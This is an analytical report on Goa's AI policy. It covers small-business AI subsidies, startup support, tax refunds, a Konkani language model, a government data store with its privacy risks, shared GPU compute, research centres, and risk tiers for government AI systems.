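The cabinet gave a fifth of the policy's money to two business schemes. The Udyam AI Scheme is for small firms that could use AI in their work, and the Goa AI Startup & Innovation Promotion Scheme is mainly for companies that build it. The government has not announced the full terms of either. The May 2026 draft is still the best guide to how the support might work, although the final rules may differ.

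### Udyam AI in the draft

The Government of Goa's draft calls the small-business programme Udyam AI ("udyam" is Hindi for enterprise) in the main entry and the performance targets, but AI Disha in the preamble, a passage on credit and an annexe on other states. The main entry describes Udyam AI as "restructured", so AI Disha was probably the name of an earlier version that the drafters did not fully replace. The cabinet kept the name Udyam AI.

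A firm would go through four steps:

1. It gets a free diagnosis and a workshop to work out which of its business problems AI could solve. No firm can receive money without this step.
2. It submits a plan for putting an AI system into use, with defined outcomes. If the plan wins approval, the state pays 25 per cent of the capital cost, up to ₹10 lakh.
3. It reports after 6 and 12 months on whether the system is in use.
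4. If it has not deployed the system and cannot justify this, the state takes back a proportionate part of the subsidy.

A hotel that spent ₹20 lakh on a system for forecasting bookings would get a subsidy of ₹5 lakh. The subsidy hits its cap when spending reaches ₹40 lakh, so the state's share falls above that amount.

| Cost of the project | Subsidy | Paid by the firm | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
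| ₹4 lakh | ₹1 lakh | ₹3 lakh | 25 per cent |
| ₹20 lakh | ₹5 lakh | ₹15 lakh | 25 per cent |
| ₹40 lakh | ₹10 lakh | ₹30 lakh | 25 per cent |
| ₹80 lakh | ₹10 lakh | ₹70 lakh | 12.5 per cent |

The compulsory diagnosis is a sensible safeguard, since it should stop some firms from buying systems they don't need. Its value depends largely on who carries it out, which the draft doesn't specify, because an AI supplier would have an interest in finding problems that its own products solve. The draft also calls for Goa-based suppliers to do the work "wherever possible". With 200 firms a year in the programme, the state's 25 or so specialist AI companies would each have to handle an average of eight projects a year.

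A capital subsidy is also not well suited to the way small firms buy AI. Capital spending normally means equipment or software that the firm owns, but a guesthouse is more likely to pay a monthly subscription for a booking assistant or chatbot. The draft does not define eligible costs. If the IT Department excluded subscriptions, the subsidy would favour firms that buy hardware or commission custom software, even where a subscription would be cheaper.

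The state would pay after approving the plan but before the system was running. This would help firms that are short of cash, but the state would have to seek repayment if a project stalled. The draft does not explain how to calculate a "proportionate" recovery. If the hotel in the example installed half of its system, it might have to return ₹2.5 lakh.

Whether the state recovers the subsidy depends only on deployment. The hotel could keep the ₹5 lakh if its system ran for a year without improving its forecasts, even though the approved plan would have defined the outcomes in advance. This is defensible, because few small firms would try anything new if they had to repay the state whenever an experiment failed. But the reports should include the results, so that the department can learn which uses of AI are worth subsidising.

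The draft gives priority to managing stock, forecasting demand, automating routine processes and dealing with customers. It describes the returns on these uses as "well established" but cites no study. It also proposes to help firms with the rest of the cost by using a credit-scoring model from SIDBI, the national development bank for small industries. According to the draft, the model cut loan assessment times from weeks to hours. Faster credit would be useful to a hotel that has to raise ₹15 lakh. The draft does not say whether SIDBI has agreed to take part.

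### Which firms would benefit

The Government of Goa counted 100,353 registered MSMEs in the state on 31 July 2026, of which 98,814 were micro, 1,392 small and 147 medium-sized. The programme's 600 firms over three years would equal 0.6 per cent of the total, or 39 per cent of the number of small and medium enterprises.

The choice of firms therefore matters a great deal, but the draft's only criterion is a credible plan. Larger firms can write better plans and pay three-quarters of the cost more easily, so they would probably take most of the subsidies if the department approved the best applications. The department could reserve some places for micro enterprises, or offer them a higher subsidy rate on cheaper projects. At 25 per cent, a beach shack with a ₹2 lakh project would get only ₹50,000, which may not be worth the paperwork.

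### What happened to the capital subsidy

It is not clear whether the final policy includes the draft's 25 per cent subsidy. In August 2026 IT minister Rohan Khaunte told NDTV that the government had strengthened the policy after feedback from industry, startups and others, so its terms could have changed before the October launch. The versions reported since then are broader than the draft in some ways but much vaguer about money.

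| | Draft (May) | Launched policy (October) | Cabinet's scheme (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 200 a year | Up to 600 | At least 200 a year |
| Diagnosis | Free, and compulsory before any subsidy | Free readiness assessment | Included, price not stated |
| Advice | Only in the opening workshop | Subsidised advice and mentoring | Included |
| Data protection | Not in the programme | Guidance | Readiness checks |
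| Money for deployment | 25 per cent of capital cost, up to ₹10 lakh | Not mentioned | "Outcome-linked" assistance, amount not stated |
| Tools, computing power and training | Under other parts of the policy | Not mentioned | Included |

The figures for the launched policy come from Business Standard's short report of 5 November, which could easily have left out a subsidy. The cabinet's press release, also in Business Standard, is better evidence because it lists the parts of the scheme. The "outcome-linked" assistance resembles the draft's subsidy for plans with defined outcomes. The launched policy probably still includes some payment for deployment, but the rate and cap may differ. The department could now pay after a project succeeds, or provide services instead of cash.

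The budget is a reason to expect a smaller subsidy. At the draft's cap, the subsidy could cost ₹20 crore a year, or ₹60 crore over three years, but the two business schemes have only ₹50 crore between them for that period. Most firms, however, would spend well below the ₹40 lakh at which the subsidy reaches its cap. If the average project cost ₹20 lakh, the subsidy would come to ₹30 crore over three years. At ₹8 lakh it would be ₹12 crore, which would leave enough for advice and for the startup scheme. The department could keep the 25 per cent rate and lower the cap.

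Little of this money will be available at first. If the department divides its initial ₹10 crore in the same proportions as the whole outlay, the two business schemes will share ₹2 crore, enough for 20 subsidies of the maximum size the draft allows.

The help with data protection is a useful addition because the national rules of November 2025 gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare for their main duties under the DPDP Act. Even a small hotel holds copies of its guests' identity documents, and an AI booking system would process more of their data. A firm that took part in early 2027 could prepare for the law while setting up its AI system.

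### Startups and the route into government

The IT Department's most detailed response to the startups it had consulted was the GovTech Innovation Pipeline, a route for selling AI to the government.

Each year a government department would present a real problem, such as sorting complaints or predicting crowds at a beach. Startups would compete to solve it at a hackathon with a prize pool of ₹10 lakh. The best solution would move to a funded pilot, and the department would adopt it in full if it met the evaluation criteria. The draft promised a faster purchasing procedure for adopted solutions and public reports on pilot results. It also set aside some low-risk government pilots for startups.

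For a young company, the contract would be worth much more than the prize, because having a government customer can persuade other buyers that a product works. But pilots often end without a purchase, and the draft does little to prevent that. It budgets for pilots, but the department using the system would presumably have to pay for full adoption. If the department had not planned for the expense, it would have to wait for the next annual budget, and the startup might run out of money by then. The IT Department planned to measure the share of pilots that reach full use but did not set a target. It should require a department to reserve money for adoption before posing a problem for companies to solve.

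The state would also have to create a non-profit, known in Indian law as a Section 8 company, to run the pipeline. The same company would run the Goa AI Lab, a shared workspace at one of the state's planned IT parks, with branches in the main towns. Tenants would include startups that need desks and equipment, and a help desk would advise them on patents. The draft gives no opening date.

Other support in the draft has fewer details:

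- subsidised office space for a startup's first three years of operation
- a seed fund for AI startups led by women
- grants for researchers whose AI work leads to a patent application or other filed intellectual property in tourism, agriculture or fisheries
- a programme to attract AI workers, with help in getting long-stay visas

The draft sets no amounts for the first three, and the fourth depends on the national government because the state cannot issue visas. The condition for the researcher grants is weak, since it requires only a patent application, which anyone can file, and not a granted patent. Indian law also excludes algorithms and computer programs "per se" from patents, which will limit how much the help desk can do for many software startups.

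The cabinet's startup scheme kept the Goa AI Lab, the hackathons and the government challenges. Its full title includes "Startup Funding", but the press release in Business Standard does not describe any grants, loans or investments, or mention the subsidised offices or the women's seed fund. These may appear in the scheme's detailed rules, but founders cannot count on them yet.

### Tax refunds for larger companies

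The draft's main incentive for larger companies is a refund of state goods and services tax (GST) for seven years. To qualify, an AI company would have to set up a research and development centre with at least 50 Goan employees.

The refund may be worth much less than it sounds, because Goa receives the state's share of GST only on sales to customers in Goa. A Goan company selling a service to such a customer normally adds 18 per cent, half for the national government and half for the state. On a ₹1 crore contract with a Goan hotel chain, the state's half is ₹9 lakh. The company deducts credit for tax on its own purchases, and the state could refund the rest. If the customer is a company in Mumbai, the state's portion goes to Maharashtra, and a sale to a customer abroad is an export, taxed at zero.

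A global company's research centre would typically work for its parent company overseas or for customers across India. It would therefore pay little or no GST to Goa, leaving the state almost nothing to refund. A company that sells mainly within Goa would benefit most, but such a company is unlikely to employ 50 AI researchers. The draft does not specify whether the refund also covers tax on purchases, much of which exporters can already reclaim under national law.

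The threshold of 50 Goan employees is also a problem because small research teams are common in AI, and a centre with 49 would get nothing. The draft does not define "Goan". The Government of Goa's *Skill Enhancement Scheme*, an undated set of rules for startups, asks applicants for a birth, domicile or marriage certificate, so the IT Department may use similar documents for this threshold. A strict test would exclude many of the skilled people who have moved to Goa in recent years, and this conflicts with the policy's aim of attracting them.

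The draft set a target of five global AI companies with a presence in Goa by 2028. A small rented sales office could count, since the draft set no minimum number of staff for a "presence". If all five companies opened centres that qualified for the tax refund, they would employ at least 250 Goans, and a target for jobs would be more useful. Neither Business Standard's report on the launch nor the cabinet's press release mentions the five companies or the tax refund. The launched policy does offer AI firms faster registration, which costs the state little.

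### What existing startup support shows

Goa already has a startup policy with 12 schemes, including four that the government added in November 2026. The Navhind Times named the four as the Campus Innovation, Promotion & Marketing Assistance, Skill Enhancement and Women Entrepreneur Vitality schemes. They are meant to encourage student ventures, open up markets, retrain workers and help women entrepreneurs adopt new technologies. The four schemes will reach 130 startups, about 15 per cent of the state's total.

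The Navhind Times' *30% rise in DPIIT-recognised startups after policy change* (2026) reported that the number of startups recognised by DPIIT, the national department for industry and internal trade, rose from 650 to 830 in a year. The newspaper linked the rise to an amendment of 25 September 2025, which widened the definition of a startup in Goa's policy to include MSMEs and other new units.

The amendment probably explains only part of the increase. A state cannot change the national criteria for recognition, so the wider definition could only have helped by giving more firms a reason to apply. Business Standard's *Unicorns on the beach* (2026) put the number at 132 in 2020 and 846 in September 2026. The total also grew faster in percentage terms before the amendment, by an average of 35 to 40 per cent a year from 2020 to September 2025, compared with 28 per cent in the year after it.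 The number of new startups did rise, from about 100 a year to 180, but some increase was likely anyway as the sector grew.

The Government of Goa's *Press Release Goa Innovation Startup Times 2025* (2025) put the number of registered startups in late 2025 at 703, which does not suggest a sudden jump either. The total was 53 higher than before the amendment, and it rose by another 127 by the following September.

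Some of the growth came from startups that moved to Goa. Business Standard reported that 100 to 150 arrived over two years from the Delhi region, Mumbai and Bengaluru. Founders told the newspaper they liked the quality of life and the improved internet connections. Kartikeya Tiwari, who came from Delhi and co-founded the property app GoBro, said that short distances and a small population made Goa a good place for pilots. His view supports the draft's plan for government trials.

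Because Goa is small, successful companies also look elsewhere for customers. Tiwari is expanding to Pune and Mumbai, and the Goan startup Spintly, which makes keyless entry systems, sells to national companies such as Godrej. The state plans to map the skills of Goans and match them with what founders need, which suggests that companies also have trouble finding staff. An AI startup may gain more from a trained local workforce and a first government contract than from three years of cheaper rent.

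None of these figures measures use of the startup schemes, since a firm can have national recognition without ever receiving state money. The procedure may put some firms off. Under the Skill Enhancement rules, which may predate the November scheme of the same name, a startup pays for a course first and then claims the money back. The Government of Goa allows 60 days for a decision and "ideally" another 60 for payment, so a successful applicant could wait four months. Udyam AI would be more attractive if it paid on approval, as promised in the draft.

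### Evidence on business subsidies

Supporters of subsidies for new technology usually argue that small firms know too little about it, cannot easily borrow to pay for it, and learn lessons from it that other firms can copy for free. Critics usually object that the state pays for things firms would have bought anyway. Research from other programmes supports parts of both arguments, although none of the studies below concerns AI.

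The best evidence for Udyam AI's advice comes from textile mills near Mumbai. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues arranged a month of free diagnosis for all the plants in an experiment, then gave a randomly chosen group four more months of help carrying out the recommendations. Productivity in that group rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the others. Plants that had only the diagnosis adopted far fewer of the recommended practices. These mills had hundreds of workers and got intensive, expensive consulting, so gains for Goan micro enterprises would probably be smaller. Still, the result suggests the continuing advice and mentoring added since the draft could matter more than the free workshop.

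The evidence on capital subsidies is more mixed. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues, 2019) found that raising the maximum British investment grant by ten percentage points increased manufacturing jobs by about 10 per cent in the areas affected. The whole effect came from small firms. Large companies took the money without expanding, and productivity did not improve. This supports Goa's decision to cap the subsidy and limit it to MSMEs, but counts against the tax refund for larger companies.

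A subsidised firm can also grow at its competitors' expense. Rotemberg's *Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies* (2019) studied India's 2006 decision to make more manufacturers eligible for small-firm support. The newly eligible firms grew, but in products with little international trade, their competitors lost almost as much as those firms gained. The same could happen if Goa paid for a hotel's marketing chatbot and the hotel took guests from nearby hotels. A hotel that used AI to waste less food or electricity would make a real saving, even if the total number of tourists stayed the same.

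Goa could produce better evidence of its own at little cost. If more than 200 suitable firms apply in a year, the IT Department could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the sales, costs and staffing of the firms it chose with those of the firms it didn't. The draft already requires subsidised firms to report at 12 months, so the main extra work would be surveying the applicants that weren't chosen.

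## The Konkani language model, public data and computing power

The training and business schemes mostly help people use AI that others have built. The state also plans to provide some of the resources needed to build AI, including a Konkani language model, government data and shared computing power. Two of the five schemes, the Konkani AI & Research Excellence Scheme and the Goa AI Infrastructure & Compute Access Scheme, cover this work. As with the business schemes, most of the details come from the draft.

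### Why Konkani is difficult

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. During training, it processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In the process, it learns grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of questions and good answers to make it useful as an assistant.

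Konkani has too little material for either stage. The 2011 census counted 2.26 million native speakers, many of them outside Goa. Volunteers needed more than a decade to build a Konkani Wikipedia, according to Homegrown's *Inside The Volunteer Efforts That Built A Konkani Wikipedia*. Official documents in Konkani are scarce too. Notes by Goa University (2023) on a machine translation project mention a single administrative file at the university with all its correspondence in Konkani, and staff still had to find it.

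Konkani also lacks some vocabulary, and a model cannot learn the usual word for something if speakers have not settled on one. In its notes, the university called for an official body authorised to approve and coin new terms. In July 2026, the Government of Goa (2026) was still preparing scientific and technical terms with a national commission.

Konkani is also written in several scripts, mainly Devanagari (the script of Hindi and Marathi), the Roman alphabet and, in Karnataka, the Kannada script. The Konkani name for Goa is गोंय in Devanagari and "Goem" in Roman letters, and a computer does not treat these as the same word unless it is programmed or trained to. Each script therefore has only part of an already small supply of text.

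Models writing Konkani in Devanagari can also easily slip into Marathi or Hindi, because far more text in those languages exists in that script. Fernandes and Patkar call this "language contamination" in *Konkani LLM* (2026) and tested for it at their engineering college in Goa.

### Which script?

Goa's official language law of 4 February 1987 made Konkani the state's sole official language, according to the Government of Goa's *Konkani Official Language Day Celebrated* (2026). The law defines Konkani as the language written in Devanagari script but also allows Marathi for official purposes. Roman script has no official status, although many Goan Catholics write in it and much of the state's popular theatre and songwriting uses it.

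Roman-script writers object that the definition disadvantages their work in schools, government offices and literary awards, and they have campaigned for equal status. Successive governments have given grants to some Roman-script institutions but left the definition unchanged. Official bodies tend to follow the legal definition. For example, the Goa Konkani Akademi accepted only Devanagari when it asked for entries of up to 500 words for an encyclopedia of people who had served the language, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa Konkani Akademi Announces* (2026).

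The draft does not specify a script for the Konkani model. A model limited to Devanagari would suit official documents but be much less useful to people who read and type Konkani in Roman letters. Adding a simple converter would not fully solve this. Fernandes and Patkar tried automatic conversion in their early training data and found that it introduced pronunciation errors that clashed with the dialects.

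The Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr, a Jesuit institute with long experience of Roman-script Konkani, is one of the partners in the draft, so the state may well intend to cover both scripts. Speech would also help, since a farmer who asks a question aloud and hears the answer does not need to choose a script. But a speech system would have to handle Konkani's dialects. IIT Madras and Goa University have invited residents of Tiswadi, the area around Panaji, to record their local dialect for ₹500 each, according to Gomantak Times' *Join IIT Madras’ project on AI technology for Goa’s Konkani language*.

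### From agreement to launch

The IT Department signed an agreement with the national government's BHASHINI division in August 2025, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Sets Roadmap for Citizen-First Digital Transformation* (2025). Under the draft, the two would develop the model with Goa University and the Konknni Kendr and release it as open source, so that anyone could use and adapt it. Goa University also has a Konkani computer laboratory, set up with national government funding, according to a reply in the Parliament of India.

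The model would be part of government services by March 2028. The Government of Goa's draft planned several Konkani services:

- a chatbot on the GoaOnline portal, also in Hindi and English, by 2027
- an app with advice for cashew, paddy and coconut farmers
- a tourist assistant in six languages, including Portuguese and Russian

The draft proposed that the developers learn from IndicTrans2, a translation model from the AI4Bharat group at IIT Madras that covers Konkani and 21 other Indian languages, and from two existing translation systems at IIT Kanpur.

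On 17 July 2026 the department and BHASHINI held a workshop in Panaji to train officials to use language tools. IT minister Rohan Khaunte gave the official gazette as an example. The Goan's *Goa launches BHASHINI workshop to boost Konkani AI, voice-based citizen services* (2026) reported that the department that prepares the Konkani edition was uploading notifications in English, and that he wanted farmers and others to receive them directly in Konkani. IANS's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026) reported demonstrations of translation, speech recognition and script conversion. One session dealt with expanding the Konkani datasets.

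BHASHINI launched a Konkani model for text and speech at the Goa AI Tech Conclave on 22 and 23 October, according to The Navhind Times' *Konkani language model launched at Goa AI Tech Conclave* (2026). The launch came well before 2028, the draft's date for using the model in public services. The work is clearly unfinished, because four weeks later the cabinet approved a scheme to develop and release a Konkani model, which probably means improving this one.

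The state has since started a pilot campaign called Data Daan ("data donation"). It asks Konkani speakers, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute and check language material (Patnaik, 2026, *State launches ‘Data Daan’ drive to refine Konkani AI model*). Checking the material is as important as collecting it, because errors in a small dataset have a large effect.

Getting people to contribute may be the harder part. An earlier online game that collected Konkani vocabulary signed up 94 people, but only 25 played, although the pandemic made recruitment difficult. Data Daan seems to rely on unpaid help, since "daan" means donation. The state could pay contributors a modest fee, as the Tiswadi project did, and pay more for dialects with few recordings. It should also tell them whether their recordings will be released openly, since a voice can identify the speaker.

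### How well do models handle Konkani?

The best available measurements come from Fernandes and Patkar, whose models are separate from the state's. They used Google's Gemini to generate most of their roughly 106,000 training examples, which are in Devanagari, Roman and Kannada scripts. They then fine-tuned several open models on these examples, giving the existing models further training for a particular purpose.

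The researchers wrote 200 test sentences in Roman-script Konkani and prepared versions in the other two scripts and in English. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures how closely an output's wording matches a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Konkani to English | Roman to Devanagari | Devanagari to Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 86.8 | 78.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 31.9 | 13.4 |
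| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | 44.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after fine-tuning | 50.3 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before fine-tuning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen, a fairly small open model, could barely handle Konkani. Afterwards, it came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude in translation and beat both at converting between Devanagari and Roman script. This is good evidence that Goa can get a useful model by adapting an existing one, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building one from scratch.

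Gemini's BLEU score of 87 for translation is suspiciously high, because two good translators seldom choose the same words. Someone might have used Gemini to help prepare the English references, although the paper describes the test items as human-annotated. The test is also small, and newer commercial models may do better.

A more important limitation for Goa is that the researchers tested translation from Konkani to English, while Khaunte's gazette example needs English to Konkani. That direction is usually harder for a model with little Konkani training. Mistakes in a gazette can be serious. If a notification gives villagers 30 days to object to a change in land use, a mistranslated deadline could cause them to miss their chance. A human translator should check such notices before publication.

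The results also raise the question of why the state needs its own model if Gemini already handles Konkani well. Departments could run an open model without paying a company for each use, and they could keep citizens' questions on servers in India. IT director Kabir Shirgaonkar also said in a Government of Goa press release that the model would help "digitally preserve and promote" Goa's heritage. These are reasonable arguments, but the state should compare its model with commercial ones in both directions and in both of Goa's main scripts before making every department use it.

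### The Goa AI Kosh

The Goa AI Kosh ("kosh" means a treasury or store) would hold anonymised government datasets on land, fisheries, health, tourism, climate and transport. In March 2026 Khaunte told the Assembly that the IT Department was already working on it, according to ThePrint. The state would also contribute datasets to the national AI Kosh, part of the IndiaAI Mission.

Software would get the data through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to request information from another. At present, a startup that wants to forecast fish prices might have to negotiate with the Fisheries Department for records and then clean up spreadsheets in different formats. With an API, its program could retrieve the latest catch data every morning in the same format. The Government of Goa's draft would require all departments to use standard formats and descriptions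 and to update their data at standard intervals.

A State Chief Data Officer, of at least joint secretary rank, would run the store and keep a public catalogue of its contents, which was due by March 2027. The officer would also set the rules for sharing data between departments, oversee data quality and make sure departments comply with the DPDP Act. A senior rank would help because departments often have little reason to share data and some reason to fear that outsiders will find mistakes in it.

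But the officer would be responsible for both releasing data and protecting privacy, and these aims can conflict. The draft measures the store's success by the number of datasets published and in active use, without setting a target, so the officer would be under some pressure to release data. A separate privacy reviewer with the power to stop a release would be safer.

### Finding a person in anonymous data

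Deleting names does not make data anonymous. If the Health Department published a list of hospital admissions without names or addresses, each row could still show the patient's village, sex, year of birth, month of admission and diagnosis.

In a village of 3,000 people, about 19 on average share any given sex and year of birth. If one person in 20 goes into hospital each year, the list will contain only about one row per group. A neighbour who knows that the 58-year-old man across the road was in hospital in March can probably find his row and read his diagnosis.

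The department could reduce the risk by giving less detail. Goa has 12 talukas (sub-districts), which average about 120,000 people each. If the list gave only the taluka and a ten-year age band, about 7,600 people would match the man's description, and around 380 of them would have been in hospital that year. This would prevent the neighbour from picking him out, but it would also prevent researchers from using the list to find a dengue outbreak in one village.

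Goa's small population makes people with rare characteristics easier to identify in public data. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 15 patients in Goa and more than 1,100 in neighbouring Maharashtra. Even a statewide table of Goa's cases by age and sex could identify someone. Goa also has only about 300 fishing households, according to the draft, so records of catches by landing site and type of boat could reveal one family's income.

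The Government of Goa's draft requires every release to include a written account of how the department anonymised the data and an assessment of the remaining risk that someone could identify a person. But the draft sets no minimum group size, does not specify who must approve the assessment, and does not forbid users from trying to identify people.

A single assessment is not enough because the store's API would carry live data and users could combine datasets. Each update can create a new group containing only one person. A health table and a land table might each be safe alone, but together they could identify the only 80-year-old landowner in a village with a particular illness. The department should therefore assess likely combinations and repeat the assessment when the data changes.

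The draft's budget includes "privacy-preserving data enclaves" for the most sensitive records. These are secure systems in which approved researchers can analyse data but take away only the results. An enclave would be the best place for detailed hospital records, but the draft does not require departments to use one.

### About 100 GPUs

In the early days of the Goa AI Mission, Shirgaonkar described setting up GPUs as the government's "predominant focus", according to NDTV's *Coastal Charm To Tech Ambition*. The draft still planned a computing facility of about 100 GPUs, but instead of buying them, the state would partner with C-DAC (the national government's supercomputing centre), its AI computing system AIRAWAT, and approved cloud companies. Startups, researchers and government bodies would get access at reduced prices.

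Renting GPUs is a sensible choice for a small state. GPUs lose much of their value within a few years and need a reliable power supply, cooling and specialist staff. At the IndiaAI Mission's price of ₹65 per GPU per hour, running 100 GPUs all day for a year would cost about ₹5.7 crore. Three years would cost ₹17 crore, roughly a third of the ₹50 crore the cabinet set aside for infrastructure. Buying the chips and servers would probably cost several times as much as a year's rent.

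The draft does not name a type of GPU, so it is unclear how much computing power 100 of them would provide. A new GPU can do several times the work of an older one. One hundred high-end GPUs would be ample for adapting and running models. The Qwen model in the Konkani tests has 14 billion parameters and needs about 28 gigabytes of memory in its usual form, while a single high-end GPU has at least 80.

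Fernandes and Patkar fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They used GPUs that the cloud company Modal provided. A college or startup in Goa could do similar work with a few of the state's GPUs.

Running a model for the public takes little computing power at Goa's scale. One GPU that produced one answer a second could produce 86,400 a day. The cabinet's scheme gives public bodies up to a tenth of the capacity, or about 10 GPUs, which should be enough for several chatbots. Speech and video analysis would need more.

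Goa would have far too few GPUs to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world. In practice, 100 high-end GPUs can perform about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so Goa's GPUs would need around 16 years to do the same. The leading companies now use far more computing power than GPT-4 needed.

The same GPUs could train a small 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in less than a month, but nowhere near that many tokens of Konkani exist. Spending more on GPUs would do little to improve the Konkani model, and the state would gain more by using the money to collect and check text and speech.

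The draft scheduled the GPUs for the year from April 2028, after the GoaOnline chatbot and the wider use of the Konkani model, so the state will need BHASHINI's servers or the national pool until then, unless the cabinet's scheme brings the date forward. If those arrangements work well, Goa may not need a separate facility.

### Three research centres

The draft proposes three research centres, one for the coast and environment, one for healthcare and life sciences, and one for tourism, heritage and hospitality. Each would get ₹10 crore over five years, or ₹2 crore a year, which could pay for a small team and some equipment but not a major laboratory.

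Each centre would need at least three AI systems a year in use by companies or government bodies to keep its state funding. Part of the funding would depend on how much industry used the centre's work. The state's annual AI report would flag any research that nobody had published or adopted after two years.

Publicly funded research often ends with a paper that no hospital or hotel uses, so a small state has good reason to want practical results. But three systems a year is a demanding target for a centre with ₹2 crore. Even if it spent all of that on the systems, it would have about ₹67 lakh for each, including salaries. Over five years, the three centres would have to produce 45 systems.

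The requirement to deliver three systems a year would also affect the centres very differently. The tourism centre could easily meet it by supplying booking assistants to three hotels. The healthcare centre would need to test a diagnostic tool on patients before any responsible hospital used it, which could take years. A model of coastal erosion needs measurements over several monsoons. Under this pressure, researchers would probably choose simple software that private companies could build anyway.

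The IT Department could avoid this effect and still emphasise use by judging each centre over three years and giving more weight to systems that solve harder problems. It should also exempt the first year, when a new centre will still be hiring. For the coastal centre, one flood warning system that local councils rely on would be worth more than a dozen chatbots.

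## Risk tiers and checks on AI used by the government

The government would be one of the main users of this data and computing power. The draft proposes AI systems for hospitals, schools, beaches, mines and public offices, and sorts them into four tiers by the harm they could do. Departments would have to classify every system they buy, build or use, with a target of finishing by December 2027.

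### The four tiers

| Tier | Definition in the draft | Examples | Requirements for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses that the state will not buy, deploy or permit in functions it controls | Social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour), untargeted mass scraping of biometric data, routine emotion recognition in schools and workplaces | A ban |
| High risk | Systems that "materially influence" decisions about people's rights, entitlements, health, safety or legal standing | Diagnostic support in public hospitals, scoring for benefits, student assessment, law enforcement tools | Four conditions before use, then yearly outside audits |
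| Medium risk | Systems for running operations that could affect safety or rights | Managing tourist crowds, traffic routing that affects emergency services, checking building plans | None specified |
| Low risk | Internal productivity and analysis with no direct effect on citizens | None given | Data protection and cybersecurity rules |

The structure resembles the European Union's AI Act, which also bans some uses and sets conditions for others. The Government of Goa planned to monitor "compliance with the GDPR and AI Act" when buying AI. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and neither law would normally apply to a hospital in Goa. The drafters may have copied the phrase from a European template.

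The most important boundary is between high and medium risk, because high-risk systems must meet four conditions, while the medium tier adds no conditions of its own. The draft's examples do not always match its definitions. The draft puts software that checks building plans in the medium tier, but if the software recommends rejecting a family's plans, it influences a decision about their legal rights. A second definition of high risk, in the annexe, adds the safety of critical infrastructure. This could cover the planned software for deciding which bridges need repair, which otherwise looks medium-risk.

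A department in a hurry would have good reason to choose the medium tier, and the draft names no one to check that choice. The Risk Classification Schedule, a more detailed list that was due in September 2026, should settle many of these cases.

### Four conditions for high-risk systems

A department could not put a high-risk system into service until it had met all four conditions:

1. It has completed an AI Impact Assessment and obtained approval for it.
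2. It has a Human Oversight Plan.
3. It has filed documentation of the model and its data with the IT Department.
4. The system's security and logging controls meet the State AI Assurance Standard.

If a department wanted to use software to score pension applications, the assessment might reveal that the software tends to reject people whose names are spelled differently in different records. The oversight plan could require an officer to review every rejection. The documentation would list the past decisions the developers used for training, and the logs would let an auditor reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant.

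The draft does not specify who approves the assessment. If the head of the department that wants the software can approve the assessment, the first condition will be weak. The fourth condition has a more basic problem, since the draft gives no author or deadline for the State AI Assurance Standard. If the condition is read literally, no high-risk system could start until someone writes the standard.

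Human oversight can also become a formality. IT minister Rohan Khaunte told the Legislative Assembly in March 2026 that AI "will support human decision-making", ThePrint reported. But an officer who had to review 200 applications in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Most officers would probably accept the software's score unless something looked obviously wrong. The plan should limit the number of cases per officer and record how often officers overrule the software. If they almost never do, the department should investigate whether they are really reviewing the cases.

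The conditions apply when a system goes into service, so it is unclear whether they cover systems already running, such as the chatbot on the GoaOnline portal. The high-risk tier includes generative AI in public-facing services that can produce "synthetic media", and the draft's definition of a deepfake counts text as synthetic media. On that reading, an ordinary chatbot that writes its own answers would be high risk. The state should set a date by which existing systems must meet the same conditions as new ones.

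### Planned uses

The Government of Goa listed several dozen uses of AI but assigned only some of them to a risk tier. The last column below shows which tier the others would fall into under the draft's definitions.

| Area | Main systems planned | Probable tier |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | Sea weather and fishing zone advice, fish identification and grading, price forecasts, tracing of seafood exports | Possibly high for sea weather, medium or low for the rest |
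| Farming | Crop advice in Konkani, pest detection from phone photos, irrigation advice from satellite images | Medium |
| Tourism | Crowd prediction, beach cameras, alerts when a site nears its visitor limit, sustainability ratings for hotels and beach shacks | Medium, but high for some uses of cameras |
| Health | Diagnostic support, remote triage, outbreak prediction, control of medicine stocks | High for diagnosis and triage |
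| Mining and environment | Satellite monitoring of mines, a compliance dashboard, prediction of river and lake water quality | High where a finding leads to enforcement |
| Public services | Sorting of complaints, help with right-to-information requests, traffic management, building plan checks | Mostly medium |

The fishing advice shows how hard it can be to apply the tiers. A wrong forecast could lead a crew to sail into a storm, which suggests high risk. But the crew decides whether to sail, and the definition does not specify whether it covers private decisions or only official ones. Farmers would have some protection against bad or inaccessible advice, because the state would keep offline channels open alongside the app.

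### Hospitals and schools

Diagnostic support in public hospitals is clearly high risk, so a hospital would have to meet all four conditions before using it. The draft also requires the tools in district hospitals to be "assistive, not autonomous". A program could mark a suspicious area on a chest X-ray, for example, but a doctor would make the diagnosis.

The draft plans remote triage for primary health centres and for sub-centres, the smallest public clinics, which often have no doctor on site. A nurse may be the only person available to question the software if it advises that a patient with chest pain can wait until morning. The draft requires human oversight but does not specify the overseer's qualifications. The plan should guarantee that a doctor is available by phone for triage.

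Software that predicts which pupils will drop out of school is probably high risk too. The draft's examples include "student assessment", and a prediction could affect who gets extra help. But a school might argue that the software only flags pupils for a conversation and does not assess them. The IT Department should name dropout prediction in the Risk Classification Schedule, because a wrong prediction can affect a child for years.

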